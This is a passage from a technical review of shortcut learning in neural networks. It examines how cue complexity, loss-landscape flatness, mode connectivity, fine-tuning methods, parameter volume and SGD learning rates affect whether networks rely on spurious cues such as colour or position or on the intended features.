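Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, later repeated the preference test with ensembles of 100 ResNet-18s on coloured DSprites, UTKFace and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the competing cues were pale skin and an oval face. Under ordinary training, all 100 networks relied most on colour in DSprites, ethnicity in UTKFace and pale skin in CelebA. These results support the original findings about cue preference with a larger convolutional network and many more runs, although two of the original researchers, Luca Scimeca and Seong Joon Oh, also worked on the repeat. The researchers did not repeat the landscape measurements.

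The 100% figures are shares of networks, not accuracies. The researchers assigned each network to the cue on which it scored highest, so a network could count as following ethnicity even if it also used gender somewhat.

They also tried to make the networks differ from one another. Alongside the diagonal images, they used unlabelled images with other combinations of cues and added a training term that rewarded disagreement on these images. Depending on the version of this term, between 1% and 16% of the DSprites networks favoured a cue other than colour. In the version with the largest effect, 13% followed scale, 2% orientation and 1% shape. Scale was therefore the most common alternative to colour, as the complexity estimates would predict, and very few networks followed shape, despite its larger measured basin.

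This version also reduced average accuracy on ordinary diagonal images from 100% to 72.9%. Some of the networks may have become more diverse by learning the task less well, so these percentages are not a reliable count of alternative solutions.

### How the amount of data changes the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use another estimate of complexity, which allows them to predict when a network will change cues. They treat learning as a way to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A rule has a fixed cost, the number of bits needed to describe the rule itself, and a further cost for each label that it predicts imperfectly:

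total cost = (cost of the rule) + N × (average cost per label)

where N is the number of training images. The theory predicts that a network will learn the rule with the lowest total.

In one experiment, digits from 0 to 4 have one label and digits from 5 to 9 the other. The digit's shape determines the label completely, while its colour, red or green, predicts the label 75% of the time. Encoding each label takes about 0.81 bits with a colour rule and none with a perfect shape rule. If the shape rule took 4,000 more bits to describe, it would give the shorter total description (rule plus labels) only above about 4,900 images (4,000 divided by 0.81). With fewer images, the simpler but less reliable colour rule should be preferred.

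The researchers trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers on datasets of different sizes and found the size at which the networks' main cue changed. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 across their experiments. The theory compares rules that use only one cue, but the networks changed gradually and used both cues near the predicted size.

In a second type of experiment, shape predicted the label only 85% of the time, and colour predicted it only in combination with a pattern of pixels at the right edge of the image. To use this combination, a network had to memorise which of two groups each of 100 pixel patterns belonged to. Networks used shape at intermediate dataset sizes but switched to the more predictive combination when they had enough data. More data can therefore move a network either towards or away from the intended feature.

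In a diagonal dataset like the one Scimeca and colleagues used, every cue predicts every label perfectly, so the formula's per-label term is zero for each rule and only the term for the rule itself remains. The network should therefore choose the rule for which that term is smallest, however many diagonal images there are. Breaking the correlation between the cues would change the choice.

This result supports an explanation based on simplicity, but it doesn't measure volume. Marty and colleagues estimate how complex a rule is by training networks on data in which only one cue predicts the label and adding up the excess loss on new examples before the network has learned the cue. A cue that a network can learn from few examples therefore counts as simple by definition. The method is useful for predicting what happens when cues compete, but "simple" here means almost the same as "easy to learn".

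### Does the choice depend only on the cues?

All three architectures showed the same order of preference, so Scimeca and colleagues suggest a common cause that "depends solely on the nature of the cues, rather than the architectures". This does not hold in general, because in the stars and moons example only the fully connected network followed location.

The activation function, the formula that converts a unit's input into its output, can also affect which cue a network relies on. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) tests networks on collages that join an MNIST digit to a CIFAR picture, with both parts predicting the label. Networks with ordinary ReLU units relied mostly on the simpler digits. Of two learned activation functions, one shifted reliance towards the digits and the other towards the pictures. With enough training, however, reliance still moved mainly to the simple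 features.

The order in which a network sees the data may matter too. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) argues that networks rely less on a cue later if it is visible but unreliable early in training. It distinguishes this from blurring or degrading the early images, since a degraded image can still contain a colour that perfectly predicts the label. If this is right, the final training set alone is not enough to predict which cue a network will prefer.

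Li and colleagues offer a rival account of why colour ranks first, in which networks quickly learn the features with the greatest variance. They studied digits whose colour matched the label 90% of the time and measured how far the average image of each colour group lay from the overall average. They did the same for the two groups of digits and found that colour explained more of the variation in the raw pixels than the digit classes did.

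On DSprites, variance might produce much the same ranking as complexity. The symbols appear at random positions, so the average image of each class is a blur. Changing the symbol's colour changes the blur's colour, and changing the symbol's scale changes the blur's brightness, because larger symbols cover more pixels. Rotating the symbol has almost no effect on either. This argument is rough, but it means that colour ranking first and orientation last is not by itself evidence for complexity over variance. A better experiment would vary complexity and variance separately, for example by making the colours so similar that colour remained a simple rule but accounted for little of the pixel variation.

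### Position as a competing cue

Scimeca and colleagues did not test position as a cue, although DSprites records where each symbol is. Position varied at random in their training images, so it could not predict the label. Their results therefore provide no direct evidence about whether networks prefer position to shape or whether position solutions have wide basins. Their complexity estimates cannot answer these questions either, because how hard it is for a network to read position depends heavily on its architecture.

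*DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that could test position directly. Its software generates images of MNIST digits and controls six factors independently (position, hue, lightness, scale, shape and texture). Experimenters select three classes of each factor and can make any two factors agree perfectly in training while the other four vary at random. Pairing shape, as the intended feature, with position gives a three-class version of the 3s and 7s. Testing the network on the off-diagonal images, where shape and position disagree, then shows which of the two it uses.

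Eulig and colleagues caution that their choice of classes is arbitrary and that the benchmark does not measure a factor's general ability to act as a shortcut over another. The same caution applies to the DSprites ranking. Red, green and blue are easy to distinguish, and three similar shades of red could produce a different ranking. The outcome could also depend on how far apart the positions are and on whether the digits are as distinct as 0 and 1 or as similar as 3 and 8.

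## Loss surfaces measured around positional shortcuts

Scimeca and colleagues did not include position, but four other studies examine the loss landscape with a cue that depends, or nearly depends, on location.

### A white patch on the even digits

Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, trained networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They added a small white patch to the same corner of every even digit in the training set and left the odd digits unpatched, so the cue was the patch's presence, not its position. A translation-invariant network could use this cue, but it could not use Suhail and Sethi's white squares, which differed between classes only in position.

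The study tracked the *mutual information* between an image and the network's internal representation of it. This is the number of bits by which knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the image. A representation that recorded only "patch" or "no patch" would carry at most 1 bit, while one that recorded which of the ten digits was present could carry up to 3.3 bits. A drop in mutual information during training might therefore indicate a switch to the shortcut.

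When every even digit had the patch, mutual information rose at first and then fell sharply. The loss on clean test images increased after the fall began. Adnan and colleagues conclude that the network passes through a better region of solutions before it learns the patch.

Adnan and colleagues then put the patch on between 50% and 100% of the even digits, using 1,000 training images. If half the digits are even, the rule "even if there is a patch, otherwise odd" labels 75% of the images correctly when half the even digits have the patch, and all of them when every even digit does. The network therefore had to learn something about the digits unless every even digit had the patch. Mutual information ended lower when more of the even digits had the patch, and it fell much less when only some of them did. They speculate that reaching the shortcut's minimum permanently harms a network's ability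 to find solutions that generalise.

Their method is a poor test of that idea. Mutual information is hard to calculate for ordinary networks, so they calculated an upper bound for infinitely wide networks trained with squared error. The output of such a network is linear in the changes to its parameters, so the squared loss is convex. A convex loss has no separate basins where training could get stuck, so basins cannot explain the fall in mutual information in these networks.

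### The loss between start and finish

Adnan and colleagues also plotted the loss along the straight line from the starting parameters θ₀ to the final parameters θ*:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ*, with α running from 0 to 1

The loss around θ* is described as "surprisingly flat" after training with the patch, whereas training without it produced a valley. The optimiser also stayed closer to the straight line when the patch was present.

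The plot shows the loss along a single direction in a space of many dimensions, and its horizontal axis, α, is the fraction of the distance travelled. It does not measure the curvature of the solution, which the study leaves to future work. If the total distance is d and the curvature along the line is λ, the loss close to θ* rises by about ½λd²(1 − α)². Halving d would make the plotted rise a quarter as large without any change in curvature. If a network learned the patch by moving its parameters only a little, its loss could look flat in this plot even if the solution were not flat.

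*What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?* (Vlaar and Frankle, 2021) reports more general tests of such plots, mainly with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Pretraining on ImageNet removed barriers along the line from initial to final parameters and improved test accuracy, while training on less data also reduced barriers but lowered accuracy. Vlaar and Frankle conclude that the shape of the loss along this line does not reliably indicate test accuracy. In a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, the loss even fell steadily along lines to the final parameters from random points other than the starting point of training.

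Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, also found that the loss usually falls steadily along the straight line from the initial weights to the trained weights. They could break this pattern by encouraging the weights to move far from their initial values. The two studies give good reason to doubt that the shape of a line plot reveals which rule a network has learned, although neither examined shortcuts.

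### One pixel per class

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, used a cue whose position does matter. They wanted to prevent unauthorised use of published images by making them useless for training. For each class in CIFAR-10, they searched all 32 by 32 positions and eight extreme colours for a single-pixel change that would be large and consistent across the images of that class. They then made that change in every training image of the class.

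They tested the trained networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where guessing would score 10%:

| Network | Trained on clean images | Trained with one changed pixel |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (convolutional) | 70.3% | 22.2% |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 94.0% | 15.6% |
| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 94.1% | 11.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (convolutional) | 96.1% | 12.8% |
| CVT-7-4 (transformer) | 87.5% | 18.2% |
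| CCT-7-3×1 (transformer) | 89.0% | 18.0% |

Training cropped and flipped images at random, so the pixel's position was only roughly fixed when a network received the image. Larger networks also learned the shortcut. WideResNets with 0.37 million to 146 million parameters scored between 14.7% and 21.8%.

To see whether the networks relied on place or colour, the researchers trained ResNet-18 with only one of these cues fixed for each class. It scored 46.2% on clean images when the place was fixed and the colour random, and 85.3% when the colour was fixed and the place varied. Place was therefore the more damaging cue, but much of the effect came from combining it with colour. Accuracy also varied with the choice of pixel. When the researchers gave each class a randomly chosen fixed place and colour, it averaged 50.7% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 11.3 points.

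They also transferred the pixel changes between training images, so that the pixel and the object usually indicated different classes. The ResNet-18 trained with changed pixels gave 72.4% of these images the pixel's label, compared with 9.8% for one trained on clean images. This is better evidence that the network followed the pixel than low accuracy on clean images would be, because a network that had learned nothing useful could also have low accuracy.

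### The surface around the pixel solution

Wu, Chen and colleagues plotted the loss surface around ResNet-18 after training on clean images and after training on images with changed pixels. The surface was much flatter with the changed pixels, and they conclude that this minimum would be harder to escape.

However, the two networks differed in their training data as well as in the rule they followed. The changed images are much easier to classify, and an easy task might have a flat loss surface whichever rule the network follows. A fairer comparison would measure both networks' loss on the changed images. The network trained on clean images would suit this comparison because it classified 99.5% of the changed training images correctly.

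That high accuracy also makes another of their results more informative. They took a ResNet-18 trained on clean images and trained it further on the changed ones. It began close to a solution based on the objects but ended up relying on the pixel. As in Scimeca and colleagues' retraining test, a wide basin around the pixel solution could explain this, but so could the speed with which the new cue reduces the loss.

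The researchers themselves argue that the network learns the shortcut because gradient descent finds solutions near its starting point, and the pixel solution is nearer than one based on objects. When training accuracy first reached 90%, the parameters had moved much less from their starting values when trained on images with the changed pixels than when trained on clean images.

A basin's distance from the starting point does not measure its width, since a narrow basin can lie close by. The measured distance also depends on how quickly the network learns. With the changed pixels, the networks reached high training accuracy within several passes through the data, much sooner than with clean images, so their parameters had fewer updates in which to move. The result fits an explanation based on learning speed at least as well as one based on basin width. If the white patch on the even digits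 also shortened the distance travelled, that would account for some of the flatness in Adnan and colleagues' line plot.

### Answer position in text

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, compared loss surfaces on the same data. Their models read a passage and a question, then select the words in the passage that answer it. They compared three shortcuts:

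- *Answer position* looks for the answer in the first sentence.
- *Word matching* looks in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question.
- *Type matching* picks the only name of the right kind, such as the only person when the question asks "who".

They trained two pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on questions that could be answered using any of the three shortcuts, then tested them on questions where only one shortcut worked. On both datasets, SQuAD 1.1 and NaturalQuestions, the models did best throughout training on questions where only the answer's position worked as a shortcut. The models also did better when word or type matching worked than when no shortcut did, so they had learned a mixture of shortcuts.

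The researchers trained a separate model for each of three shortcuts, using questions that only that shortcut could answer. They then varied each model's weights along two random directions and plotted its loss on questions that all three shortcuts could answer. The loss surface around the position solution tended to be flatter and deeper than the others, and ranking the shortcuts by flatness roughly matched the order in which models preferred them.

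A deeper surface has a lower loss at its centre, so the models based on other shortcuts fitted these questions less well. As with the orientation solution on DSprites, the poorer fit could explain some of the steepness. Rescaling the weights could also change how steep the surfaces appear.

Shinoda and colleagues also estimated how easy each shortcut was to learn, using its *description length*, a measure similar to the complexity estimate of Marty and colleagues. They trained models from scratch on larger and larger parts of the data and used each one to predict the answers in the next part. An answer to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, and a lower total means easier learning. These are the averages over five runs, in thousands of bits:

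| Shortcut | SQuAD, BERT | SQuAD, RoBERTa | NaturalQuestions, BERT | NaturalQuestions, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position | 4.65 | 4.22 | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 | 11.76 | 8.83 |

Description lengths are comparable only within a dataset, because the datasets differ in size. On NaturalQuestions, position is clearly the easiest shortcut to learn. On SQuAD, its advantage for BERT is small. For RoBERTa, word matching has a shorter description than position, but the model still preferred position when all three shortcuts were available. Description length is therefore a good but imperfect guide to the models' preferences.

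The researchers then added SQuAD questions that could not be answered with a given shortcut. For position, BERT scored equally well on questions with answers inside and outside the first sentence when 70% of the 5,000 training questions had answers outside it. For word and type matching, a gap between questions the shortcut fits and those it doesn't remained at almost every proportion. Position therefore needed the fewest counterexamples, although a shortcut with a wide basin might be expected to need the most. This is only weak evidence against the wide-basin explanation, because questions that cannot be answered by word or type matching may simply be harder.

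### Paths between solutions

Lubana and colleagues examined the region between solutions that use different cues. They added a 3-by-3-pixel box to CIFAR-10 images, positioned according to the class. They trained some ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks on images with these boxes and others on images without them. Moving the boxes made the networks trained with them much less accurate but did not affect the others.

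Two solutions show *mode connectivity* if a continuous path joins them without a barrier. At every point t on the path, from t = 0 at one solution to t = 1 at the other, the loss must be no higher than the weighted average of the losses at the two ends:

L(γ(t)) ≤ (1 − t)L(θ₁) + tL(θ₂)

The simplest path γ is the straight line (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂. This line can cross a barrier even between two networks that compute the same function, because their units may be in a different order. For the 3s and 7s, suppose one unit responds to more ink on the left, with weights (+1, −1) for the left and right halves, and another responds to more ink on the right, with weights (−1, +1). If a second network has the same units in the opposite order, both units have zero weights halfway along the line, so the output there doesn't depend on the image.

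Lubana and colleagues therefore reordered one network's units to match the other's outputs as closely as possible. Even then, the straight paths between box-reliant and image-reliant networks had barriers, while the curved paths the researchers found did not. On images with the box removed or moved, accuracy changed along the curved paths as the network switched cues.

Earlier mathematical work proves that a connecting path exists if the activation function meets certain smoothness conditions and every layer has at least one more unit than it needs to fit the training data. The path need not have a simple shape.

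Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight path exists even after reordering, the two networks must use different cues. They prove this in a simplified setting with one hidden layer and cues of different complexity. For larger networks the evidence is experimental, and the matching method is approximate, so it may miss an ordering that would remove the barrier.

The reverse does not always hold, because a straight low-loss path can join networks that use different cues. In a linear model, if W₁x = y and W₂x = y for every training image x, the average of W₁ and W₂ also gives y, even if W₁ uses position and W₂ uses shape.

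The box experiment compares networks trained on different images, so the barrier might come from the change in data. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found similar barriers between networks trained on the same data. They fine-tuned BERT many times to decide whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer. Some models relied on shared words regardless of grammar, while others were sensitive to sentence structure. Large barriers tended to separate models in different groups, but not models in the same group. A model's group also predicted its reliance on shared words much better than its sharpness did.

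### Why fine-tuning can leave the shortcut in place

A common remedy for a shortcut is to continue training on clean images, which do not contain the cue. Lubana and colleagues found that with a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network often kept a straight low-loss connection to the original and still relied on the box. The loss on clean images does not penalise this reliance because those images contain no box, so the network can become better at recognising objects while keeping its response to boxes.

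In Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments, by contrast, the clean images contained the cue but paired it with random classes, so following the cue caused errors during training. Retraining the final layer removed most of that shortcut. In the box experiment, however, retraining the final layer on box-free images left the network heavily dependent on boxes.

Ordinary fine-tuning succeeded when the learning rate was large or when every original training image had a box. A large learning rate disrupts much of what the network has already learned, which makes fine-tuning similar to training from scratch. Networks trained only on images with boxes had learned to ignore the objects, so they had to change their rule to classify clean images at all. A network that has learned both cues can therefore be harder to correct than one that has learned only the shortcut.

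### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

Lubana and colleagues propose *connectivity-based fine-tuning* (CBFT), which deliberately creates a barrier between the new network and the original one. It minimises the sum of three terms:

L(clean images; θ) + |1 − L(boxed images; θₜ)| + (1/K) Σₖ ‖mₖ − m′ₖ‖²

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The *barrier term* pushes the loss towards 1 at θₜ, a random point on the straight line between the new network θ and the original, usually near the middle. In the *invariance term*, K is the number of classes, and mₖ and m′ₖ are the average outputs of the next-to-last layer for class k on boxed and clean images. The term brings these averages together, which discourages the network from responding to the box.

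The researchers trained ResNet-18 with boxes on 70% of the images and fine-tuned it on 2,500 clean images. They then tested it on images with no box, with the box in the right place for the object, with the box in a random place, and with the box kept but the object replaced. In the last test, the box indicates the correct label, so a network that ignores boxes should score about 10%.

| Method | No box | Right place | Random place | Object replaced |
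|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 74.9% | 98.8% | 16.3% | 91.1% |
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.8% | 98.6% | 27.7% | 78.6% |
| Retraining the final layer | 70.9% | 95.8% | 29.9% | 65.8% |
| CBFT | 73.2% | 69.2% | 72.3% | 8.6% |
| CBFT without the barrier term | 75.9% | 90.0% | 72.1% | 18.6% |
| CBFT without the invariance term | 72.9% | 65.2% | 71.3% | 8.3% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network does well on images without boxes, but the other tests show that its predictions still depend on the box. CBFT almost removes this dependence and only slightly lowers accuracy on clean images. It also keeps much of the benefit of the original training, since a network trained from scratch on the same 2,500 clean images scored only 47.5%.

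The full method is weak evidence for the conjecture about barriers, because the invariance term directly trains the network to ignore the box. The version without that term is a better test, and in it the barrier alone almost eliminated dependence on the box. But a barrier does not determine which new rule the network learns. In another dataset, where a clothing image beside each CIFAR-10 image indicated the class, the network trained without the invariance term learned to go against the cue instead of ignoring it, scoring 74.6% when the cue was absent and only 28.2% when it was correct.

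CBFT also needs both the original images and clean ones, so the user must be able to tell which images contain the cue. It worked less well on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the box's colour and position together indicated the class. When 90% of the original images had boxes, the network still assigned the box's label to 46.0% of images whose object had been replaced.

### Basins in a connected valley

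If a low-loss path joins a solution that relies on position to one that relies on shape, both lie in the same connected valley of the loss surface, and the network changes from one rule to the other somewhere along that path.

The two rules can still have separate basins of attraction. Suppose the loss is y² for a network with two parameters, x and y, and the network follows position where x is negative and shape where x is positive. Every point with y = 0 is a solution, and these points form the valley floor. Gradient descent changes only y, so x keeps its starting value. If x starts uniformly at random between −3 and 1, 75% of runs end with the position rule. This happens because the basin for position covers more of the starting range, although the valley is equally steep everywhere and no barrier separates the two rules.

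When the solutions are connected, the width of a bowl around each one is the wrong thing to measure. The basin of attraction still has a clear meaning, and so does the volume of parameter space occupied by all networks that follow a given rule, provided that one decides how to count networks that mix the cues.

A connecting path also does not mean that training can easily move between the rules. Lubana and colleagues found their curved paths by fixing both ends and optimising a point between them, but ordinary training has no known endpoint to guide it. In a paraphrase task, Juneja and colleagues found that models near the boundary between two groups could drift out of the shortcut group, but models well inside either group became more firmly established there as training continued. The ResNet-18 that switched from using the object to using a single pixel shows that training can also move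 a model away from a good solution when the new data contain an easier cue.

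## Does a wide basin explain why the shortcut is learned?

The measurements described so far show what the loss looks like around solutions that researchers had already found. To explain why training produces shortcuts, the wide-basin account needs a further argument:

1. Among the solutions that fit a confounded dataset, those that use the shortcut take up more volume than those that use the intended feature.
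2. Training tends to end where the volume is larger.
3. Training therefore tends to end in a shortcut.

The conclusion follows only if "volume" means the same thing in both premises. In the simplest version, a rule's volume is the probability that randomly drawn parameters compute it, and training picks rules in proportion to their volume. If position solutions for the 3s and 7s had a million times the volume of shape solutions, about one training run in a million would learn shape. Volumes in large parameter spaces can easily differ by much more than that, so repeated runs should nearly always learn the same rule. The 100 networks that all favoured colour on DSprites are consistent with this prediction. D'Amour and colleagues found that changing the random seed can lead to a different shortcut, which fits the prediction less well, although the volumes may be close in some tasks.

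### Simplicity and volume

The main theoretical support for the premise about volume comes from work on networks with random parameters. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, consider the probability P(f) that such a network computes a particular function f. They argue that it approximately obeys the bound

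P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. The constants a and b depend on the network and on how one draws its parameters, but not on f.

One of their examples is a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. It has 2⁷ = 128 possible input combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Among ten billion random networks, some functions appeared again and again, and the common ones were those whose list of 128 outputs was easy to compress. If all functions were equally likely, the ten billion networks would almost certainly have computed ten billion different functions.

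If the position rule were 20 bits simpler than the shape rule and a were 1, the upper bound on its probability would be 2²⁰, or about a million, times as high as the shape rule's. If a were 0.5, it would be 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as high.

The simpler rule has a higher maximum probability, but its actual probability can be lower than the more complex rule's. Suppose b = 0 and the two rules have complexities of 30 and 50 bits. Their probabilities can then be at most about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁵. If the simpler rule's actual probability were 10⁻²⁰, the more complex one could be far more likely. Valle-Pérez and colleagues expect functions drawn at random to have probabilities close to the bound, but the probability of a particular simple function can be well below it.

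The position rule has a short description ("3 if the ink is on the left"), so the bound allows it a high probability in any network. Its actual probability may well be high in a fully connected network, but it is zero in a perfectly translation-invariant one, which cannot represent the rule. The rule is therefore simple only relative to some architectures, and a general measure of complexity cannot determine how much parameter volume it occupies in a given one.

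Another problem is that the bound applies to single functions, while the premise concerns the total volume of all the functions that follow each rule. A network that uses shape can label a badly written digit in more than one way, so "the shape rule" covers many functions that agree on clear digits. If a = 1, a function with 20 more bits of complexity has a maximum probability a million times lower, but there can be up to a million times as many functions of that complexity. These two factors could cancel, so the bound does not determine the total volume for each rule.

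The landscape measurements described earlier do not fill this gap, because none gives a sound estimate of total volume. The premise is plausible for a fully connected network trained on the 3s and 7s, where position is so easy to detect, but nobody has established it by measurement.

### Does training sample solutions by volume?

Most networks learn by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) or a variant of it, in which each update uses a small random batch of training images. Full-batch gradient descent uses all the training images for every update. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) compared SGD with random sampling. They trained networks many times from random starts and counted how often each function appeared, where a function is the full list of labels a network gives to a set of test images. They then estimated how often the same function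 would appear among networks with randomly drawn parameters, counting only the networks that fitted the training data.

Drawing enough random networks is impossible for real images, so Mingard and colleagues estimated the second probability with Gaussian processes, which describe infinitely wide networks with random weights. The two probabilities correlated strongly. The researchers conclude that a function's volume mainly determines how often SGD finds it, and that settings such as batch size and learning rate have a smaller influence.

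This is good evidence for the premise about training, but not direct evidence about whether a network will learn a shortcut or the intended feature. The test images resembled the training images, so on a confounded dataset this method would count the position rule and the shape rule as the same function. Comparing the two rules would require defining functions by the labels they give to images where position and shape disagree.

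In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested the volume hypothesis, the idea that volume explains generalisation, without using gradients. Their simplest method, guess-and-check, draws parameters at random until a network labels every training image correctly. These networks did about as well on test images as networks trained with SGD, so gradients are not necessary for finding solutions that generalise.

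The comparison between SGD and random sampling covers only very small training sets, because random sampling needs too many guesses to fit larger ones. If a random network labelled each image of two classes like a coin toss, fitting 20 images would take about a million guesses and fitting 100 would take about 10³⁰. Real random networks are not quite like coin tosses, but the number of guesses still rises very quickly. The two methods could agree when trained on a few images and still differ when trained on thousands.

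Guess-and-check could still test both premises on a small version of the 3s and 7s. An experimenter would draw random networks until some fitted, say, 16 confounded images, then count how many of those networks classified by position and how many by shape. This would estimate the ratio of the volumes directly. Training networks of the same architecture with SGD on the same 16 images would show whether gradients changed the ratio. If SGD produced many more position rules than random sampling did, the explanation would have to lie in the course of training.

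### Does training seek flat solutions?

Another version of the premise gives SGD a more active role, in which the randomness of its updates drives the network out of sharp regions and leaves it in flat ones. Huang and Deng (2026) defend this view in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, a review of work that applies physics to neural networks. They compare a flat region to a physical state of high entropy, one that many microscopic arrangements can produce. A particle jostled by heat tends to spend more time in such a state, even if another state has lower energy.

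The paper's main argument is that the randomness in SGD is strongest in the directions where the loss is steepest. A random step in a steep direction raises the loss more, so a network leaves a sharp region sooner than it would if the randomness were equal in all directions.

During full-batch training, sharpness often rises to the stability limit of 2/η described earlier, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near it. This behaviour, called the *edge of stability*, may seem to show that training leads to sharp solutions. Huang and Deng respond that training with small batches usually stabilises at a lower sharpness than full-batch training at the same learning rate, which supports the idea that randomness leads to flatter solutions.

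These arguments concern the steepest directions, but a basin's volume depends on all directions. Huang and Deng also note that SGD need not reach the kind of equilibrium that physicists use to relate probability to entropy, because its randomness depends on the data and the current parameters. Without that equilibrium, SGD is not guaranteed to be proportionally more likely to end in a larger basin. They add that SGD's bias toward flatness can reverse when label noise is unequal.

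### When label noise makes SGD prefer sharpness

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, show how this reversal can come about. At a small learning rate, SGD behaves approximately as if it minimised

F(θ) = L(θ) + (η/4) × (average squared length of the batch gradient)

The second term is large when the gradients of individual batches are large, even if they cancel out over the whole dataset. Among solutions with the same training loss, SGD therefore favours those where this *gradient fluctuation* is smallest. Full-batch gradient descent does not favour these solutions, because its single gradient is zero at every minimum.

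Low fluctuation and flatness can come apart. Suppose a network has two outputs, and G₁ and G₂ measure how strongly each responds to changes in the parameters. Near a solution with squared-error loss, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues is about G₁ + G₂. The fluctuation is proportional to v₁G₁ + v₂G₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the noise in the two labels. If the variances are equal, the flattest solution also has the least fluctuation. Now let v₁ = 100 and v₂ = 1, and compare two solutions:

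| Solution | G₁ | G₂ | Sharpness | Fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 101 |
| B | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 60 |

SGD favours B, which is five times as sharp, because B responds less in the noisy output.

Xu and colleagues solve the problem exactly for *deep linear networks*, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row. In this model, SGD reaches the same sharpness from any starting point. This is the lowest possible sharpness only when the label noise is equal in all outputs. In a symmetric example with two outputs, where the noise in one has ten times the standard deviation of the noise in the other, their formula gives a solution 2.3 times as sharp as the flattest one for a two-layer network, and about six times as sharp for a very deep network.

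They found the same tendency in experiments with fully connected networks, recurrent networks and transformers, where more unequal noise led to sharper solutions. When they switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training, the sharpness stopped rising, which supports their claim that the randomness of the batches caused the rise. Their theory covers only small learning rates, and they accept that very large ones might suppress the effect.

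Telling 3s from 7s takes only one output, so the noise cannot differ between outputs, and the theory predicts that noisy labels would lead SGD to the flattest solution. But a confounded dataset of clean digits has no label noise. At an exact solution with squared-error loss, the network makes no errors, so the gradient for every image is zero whether the network uses position or shape. The fluctuation term is then zero for both rules and does not push SGD from one to the other. With cross-entropy, the loss never quite reaches zero, so a weak preference could remain. A general tendency towards flatness is therefore poor support for the premise in confounded datasets with clean labels, where the argument needs it.

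### A prediction about learning rates

Larger learning rates and smaller batches both make the updates more random. If more random training leads to flatter solutions, and shortcuts are the flattest solutions, both changes should make networks rely more on shortcuts. The sampling version of the premise predicts only a minor effect from either change.

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found a large effect in the opposite direction. In one of their datasets, Double MNIST, each image shows two digits side by side, and the left digit always determines the label. The right digit matches the label in 97.5% of the 60,000 training images, so 1,500 images contradict the shortcut. In the test images, the right digit is unrelated to the label. A network that read only the right digit would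 score 10% on the test, and one that read the left digit perfectly would score 100%. The paper is inconsistent about which digit is brighter, so it is unclear whether brightness helped make the right digit easier to learn.

The researchers trained each network until it labelled every training image correctly. Accuracy on the test images rose with the learning rate. These are the lowest and highest accuracies for each network over the range of rates they tried:

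| Network | Learning rates | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.001 to 0.5 | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Simple convolutional | 0.005 to 0.4 | 84.0% | 94.6% |
| ResNet18 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 85.4% | 95.6% |
| ResNet50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Wide ResNet101-2 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 43.1% | 96.1% |

The effect was small for the fully connected network and very large for the two largest networks. A 50-point change is hard to call second-order, so these results also cast doubt on the view that volume alone determines which rule a network learns.

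Barsbey and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the stars and moons of Geirhos and colleagues, where the shortcut is which quarter of the image contains the shape. This time, 10% of the training images contradicted the shortcut. On test images where the quarter was uninformative, a fully connected network's accuracy ranged from 74.3% to 81.2% across learning rates. A network that used only the quarter would have scored 50%. The benefit therefore extends to a positional cue, but it is modest there.

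### Why the exceptions matter

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to the few training images where the shortcut fails. Networks usually learn the easy cue first, so at first they label the ordinary images correctly and the exceptions wrongly. A large learning rate makes the weights grow quickly, which makes the outputs more extreme. The network then gives its wrong answers with great confidence, and cross-entropy penalises such mistakes heavily.

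Suppose a batch in a two-class task has 97 ordinary images and 3 exceptions, for which the shortcut gives the wrong class. If the network follows the shortcut and its output for the class it chooses exceeds the other output by k, the loss is log(1 + e^(−k)) for each ordinary image and log(1 + e^k) for each exception. The 3 exceptions contribute about 11% of the total loss at k = 1 and about 96% at k = 5. At k = 5, most of the next update comes from the exceptions, as if the experimenter had given them much more weight.

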